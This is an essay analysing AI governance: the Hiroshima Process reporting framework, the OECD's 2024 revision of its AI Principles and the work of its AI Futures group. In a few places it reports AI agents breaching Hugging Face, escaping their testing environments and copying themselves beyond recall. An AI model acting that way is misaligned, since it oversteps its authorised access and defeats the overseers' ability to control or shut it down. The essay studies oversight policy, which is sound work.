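Supporters argue that much of the benefit comes from preparing the report, whether or not outsiders learn much from it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* records that participants reported several internal benefits. According to Bogen and colleagues, these can arise because the questions give an organisation a structure for clarifying responsibilities, finding gaps and bringing scattered policies together. This is plausible, especially for a company with no established process. To answer a question about insider threats, for example, someone must first find out whether the company has a programme to address them. But the testimony comes from volunteers, and Japan has an interest in the success of the Hiroshima Process, which it launched.

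Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese companies and four American. According to Bogen and colleagues, interviewees had varied reasons for taking part and were concerned about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation. Participants also objected to the researchers' proposal to score or rank reports. One argument for a flexible format is that a model developer and a small consultancy do different work, so identical requirements could produce irrelevant or misleading answers. But without comparable reports, doing better or worse than its rivals has little effect on a company's reputation.

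Businesses also support the framework because it can lower their compliance costs. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post from July 2026, the software company Salesforce presents the framework as a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI rules. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, reports that 80% of version 2.0's questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the EU rules. A company complying with the EU AI Act can therefore reuse some of its evidence, and its report may make existing practices more visible without adding new ones.

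The most ambitious defence of voluntary reporting is based on climate reporting, which Saeri and colleagues use as a precedent. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. In 2017 a task force issued common recommendations, and researchers and regulators became familiar with comparable reports. International standards later adopted the framework, and some countries made reporting compulsory. On this view, a voluntary questionnaire is useful even if it changes little at first, because it gives lawmakers a tested set of terms and questions.

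The best evidence of changed conduct in that history comes from compulsory reporting. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. This precedent supports voluntary reporting as preparation for a law, but gives much less reason to expect voluntary reporting to change what companies do if no law follows.

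Japan may be moving toward binding rules. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 a government working group considered a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of capability to take safety measures. The draft would let the government require reports and issue orders backed by penalties, whereas the current law allows it only to investigate, guide and advise. This would be a notable step for the country that started the Hiroshima Process, but there is no evidence yet that the companies' reports influenced the draft.

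### Comparing it with a legal duty

Compulsory disclosure has its own problems. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and found 20 others missing. The lab also complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that many summaries were very difficult to find, including those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

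A legal duty still has an important advantage. Researchers can identify a missing training-data summary because the law defines who owes one, and a regulator can then demand it. Meta breaks no rule if it does not submit a Hiroshima report. But the Hiroshima reports cover far more of a company's work than its training data, and the OECD puts them all in one place.

### What would show a change in conduct

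The simplest evidence would be repeated answers to the same questions. The questionnaire changed substantially between 2025 and 2026, so the reports due in 2027 will offer the first good comparison. If more organisations then report assessing the whole system around an AI agent, their practices may have changed. Researchers would still need to ask them when they started and why, since new laws, customers or accidents could also have prompted the change.

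Comparing companies that report with those that stayed out would help separate these causes, though imperfectly, because companies that volunteer may already take safety more seriously. Researchers could reduce this problem by following both groups from before the first report, or by studying companies that joined after a government or customer began to reward participation. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count good reports in a company's favour when awarding contracts.

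Outside checks would also be needed, because an organisation can revise its answers while its practices stay the same. Bogen and colleagues want reports to show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result. Internal records could provide even better evidence. For instance, a company might show that its staff noticed a missing test while answering a question in the Hiroshima framework, added the test, and later held back an unsafe release because of the result.

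Serious incidents offer another way to check whether reporting changes what companies do. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how limited, voluntary investigations produced lessons for building safer systems. OpenAI has filed a report under each version of the framework. Outside investigators could compare its answers with the controls that failed, then test whether the changes described in its next report work in practice.

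## Can work by consensus keep up with advanced AI?

Governments at the OECD can agree on a new text within months when they want one, but they are slow to start. They have been slowest on frontier risks. Experts and OECD staff have studied these risks since 2023, but the Principles address them in one short clause.

### Five years to a revision

When ministers adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019, the Council told its digital policy committee to report on them within five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT three and a half years into that period, on 30 November 2022. The OECD (2024) acknowledged in its *Digital Economy Outlook* that the advances of late 2022 surprised many people, although some researchers had expected them.

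OECD staff reacted before governments did. They published a paper on language models in April 2023 and began a series on generative AI that September. The first change to the Recommendation was the new definition of an AI system. Its final stages were quick, and the Council adopted it 23 days after the committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023.

The OECD consulted governments for the wider review in December 2023, when it sent Working Party delegates a questionnaire on what made the Principles difficult to apply and whether they were still relevant. Some of the questions on advanced AI came from an earlier G7 survey. The report to ministers is dated 24 April 2024. Ministers adopted the revised text nine days later, on 3 May, less than three weeks before the five-year deadline.

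The timing of the revision therefore seems to have depended more on the review clause than on ChatGPT's release. Governments revised the Principles 17 months after that release, but needed only about five months to get from the questionnaire to adoption. Some drafting may have started earlier, but the need for consensus still probably explains less of the delay than the decision to wait for the scheduled review.

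### What governments changed

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) keeps all ten principles. The first, on inclusive growth and sustainable development, now mentions environmental sustainability by name.

The second principle changed more. Its heading, previously "Human-centred values and fairness", now includes the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy. Under the revised principle, those who build or operate AI systems should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. They should also have safeguards against misuse and against uses the developer did not intend. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool for audiobooks, for example, should consider that fraudsters might use it to imitate someone's relative. The 2019 principle on safety already covered "foreseeable use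 or misuse", so the idea was not entirely new.

Under the transparency principle, developers should now explain what their systems can and cannot do. But governments arguably weakened another part of the principle. In 2019 they wanted people harmed by an AI decision to be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The new text asks for plain information to help people understand an output, and only "where feasible and useful". People should still get information that enables them to challenge an output, but the text no longer asks for it to be easy to understand. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes this change the other way round, but a comparison of the two versions does not support that reading.

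The safety principle gained a clause on information integrity, which could cover tools that label AI-generated images, and another on stopping harmful systems. Governments moved its clauses on traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because both apply to every value in the Recommendation. A developer should therefore manage risks to privacy and fairness as systematically as risks to safety. Governments also added labour and intellectual property rights to the list of risks, and asked companies to adopt responsible business conduct, including by working with their suppliers and users to address harm.

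Moving a clause in the Principles can change how countries appear to perform against them. Giardini and Fritz match 74 types of regulatory requirement to the Principles. After the revision, the share they assigned to accountability rose to 32%, although no country had changed its rules. The largest increases were in Canada and the United States.

In its review, the OECD named an expert group in connection with only one of the changes. It proposed the reference to responsible business conduct "in line with ongoing reflections" of the network's group on risk and accountability. The reference appears in the 2024 version of the principle but not the 2019 version, which is some of the better evidence that the network affected a standard. However, "in line with" may mean only that the experts agreed, and staff or delegates could have drawn on the OECD's existing, separate standards on responsible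 business conduct. The group may also have influenced the transfer of risk management, which the OECD attributed to "work on accountability" without saying whose work.

### Was it too slow?

A critic could use the OECD's own documents to make much of the case that its work is slow. In November 2024 the OECD named governments' inability to keep up with technological change as one of ten priority risks from AI. Yet the revised Recommendation does not require another report until May 2029, and then only every ten years. The 2019 version had called for reports "regularly" after the first.

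*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OECD staff, shows that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months. At that rate, AI systems would go from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks, in five years. The trend may not hold, but the revised Principles already look dated in some respects because they do not mention AI agents, general-purpose models or tests for dangerous capabilities.

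One of the OECD's own experts made a related complaint at a September 2023 meeting, arguing that political processes seeking a compromise between extremes are slow and that majority support should be enough, according to the OECD (2024) summary. The expert was criticizing politics in general, though, and wanted society to benefit from AI sooner, which is a different aim from regulating it sooner.

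The OECD defends consensus by arguing that broad agreement makes a text more useful. *Evolving with innovation*, its blog post on the revision, notes that 47 jurisdictions endorse the Principles and says that shared definitions allow national rules to be "different but not conflicting". This is a good argument when applied to the definition of an AI system. A company selling software in Europe and Japan benefits if both use the same definition, and would gain less from one that arrived a year earlier but applied in only half its markets.

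The argument is weaker for the Principles themselves. General wording goes out of date slowly, which helps explain why the OECD could apply the 2019 text to generative AI and still consider it "fit for purpose overall". But a principle that asks for "appropriate" safeguards remains valid partly because it leaves others to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

Binding agreements took longer to negotiate, as the table shows.

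| Text | Starting point | Adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | decision to form an expert group, May 2018 | May 2019 | 12 months |
| OECD revision | questionnaire to delegates, December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 months |
| Council of Europe convention | first meeting of the negotiating committee, April 2022 | May 2024 | 25 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | 37 months |

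The starting points are not strictly comparable, because the EU and the Council of Europe had both done preparatory work. Amending a short, non-binding text is also much easier than writing a law. The fairest comparison is with the original Principles, which still took less than half as long as the convention.

However, EU lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, and they used the extra time to add specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. The OECD revised its text in the same month that the EU adopted the Act, but the revised text had no comparable provisions. The EU's delay also continued after adoption, because it has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

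As of September 2026, the official text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed no revision after May 2024, though it would not show a draft still under discussion in the Working Party. Governments do not have to wait until 2029 to revise it again. In 2023 they changed part of the text ahead of a scheduled review.

### A clause on stopping harmful systems

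The revised safety principle calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This provision is the part of the Principles most relevant to frontier risks. The OECD linked it to discussions about humans losing control of AI at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom and at the summits due to follow in Korea and France. Its documented origin is therefore in meetings between governments, outside the OECD's expert groups.

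The clause does not specify who must be able to stop a system, how quickly, or whether the developer should test this ability before release. It applies only "as appropriate" and does not define undue harm. The OECD describes systems being stopped "by human interaction" in its background notes, but those words are not in the clause.

These gaps may not matter much for an ordinary product, because a shop can take its chatbot offline if the chatbot starts promising refunds the shop doesn't offer. The clause's requirements are much less clear for an agent that has copied itself to other computers, or for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall every copy.

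In the survey for the review, one Adherent government questioned whether the Principles are effective against frontier risks and called for additional techniques and standards for checking that AI systems are safe.

The survey is a poor guide to how seriously governments in general take risks such as loss of control. The OECD reports that "most Adherents" saw cyber threats and disinformation as the main dangers of advanced AI, but its chart of risks reflects only seven replies. Respondents chose five risks from a ready-made list when asked about generative AI and national or regional goals.

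The OECD also argues that the Principles should focus on present dangers. According to its blog post on the revision, they address tangible risks such as privacy violations and cyberattacks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation studies in other ways, such as scanning for likely developments. This division of work is reasonable, because dozens of governments are more likely to agree on a standard if they also agree that the problem exists.

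But it only works if governments update the standard once a hypothetical risk becomes real. An article on the OECD's blog, dated 4 December 2026, opens with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. These incidents make it harder to treat loss of control as purely hypothetical, although they were not catastrophes.

### What the AI Futures group has done

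The OECD began studying extreme risks before governments revised the Principles. In March 2023 its staff held a closed workshop with a few experts as part of an initiative on global existential risks, according to its published notes (OECD, 2023). The following month it formed the AI Futures group within the network. Under the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group was to identify possible milestones in advanced AI, longer-term benefits and risks, and policies that could help. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

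The group's first large task was a survey, which the OECD began in August 2023. Members scored 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions from 0 to 10 on two scales. "Importance" combined the size of an effect with its probability. "Actionability" measured how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve if they had the political will. Staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

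For their first scenarios, staff selected items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability. This helps identify useful policies, but it can leave out a risk that experts consider grave and very hard for governments to reduce. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. They also pointed out that the survey had focused more on AI's impact than on its speed, although governments have more time to respond when change is gradual.

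The results informed the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024. Its ten priority risks, listed in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, include sophisticated cyberattacks and misaligned objectives. Loss of human control is not a separate item, though misaligned objectives could lead to it. The OECD accepts that misalignment could have catastrophic consequences, but its example is a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination. The report's policy priorities include safety research, bans on some harmful uses and action against competitive races, all of which could reduce frontier risks.

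Disagreement among the experts may help explain why loss of control was not listed separately. At the group's June 2024 meeting, Rossi suggested examining the sides of that debate to help policymakers understand it. Some members wanted to study artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) and asked what would happen if it arrived by 2027. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one said that large technology companies often promoted it to raise money. The OECD's agenda for the group's November meeting included an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

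The June meeting also considered how to publish faster. According to the OECD, the proposal was to reserve formal publications for subjects on which members' full support would add the most value, and to use blog posts and working papers for exploratory ideas. This would let experts respond quickly, but disputed subjects such as loss of control would tend to end up in documents that do not commit governments to anything.

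The 2026 paper on AI trajectories by Hobbs and colleagues, for example, describes four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI could do many professional digital tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI could match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise its own strategic goals as circumstances change. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Their evidence stops in October 2025, and AI has since advanced enough to make the scenario in which progress stalls hard to defend.

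OECD staff wrote the paper, and members of the AI Futures group commented on it. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and members of that report's writing team had themselves contributed to the OECD paper. Contributing to the safety report is a useful result for foresight work, but the report summarises evidence for governments and does not set rules.

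In a December 2026 blog article, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue for acting before the evidence on AI risks is complete. They present a guide supported by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They argue that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe AI risks are, and should therefore reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and preserve the ability to adapt. A hospital, for instance, can keep offline backups without knowing how much AI will increase cyberattacks. The three writers warn that conclusive data may come too late to prevent harm, which is a particular problem for an organisation that needs many governments to agree. The article carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the OECD's.

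There is no clear evidence that the AI Futures group's research has changed an OECD standard. Governments last amended the Recommendation six months before the group's main report appeared. The group's survey was already under way when governments were preparing the clause on stopping harmful systems, so the experts' concerns may have reached the drafters informally, but the review mentions only the safety summits. A future revision could use the research more directly, for example by stating who must be able to shut down an autonomous agent and how its developer should test that ability before release.
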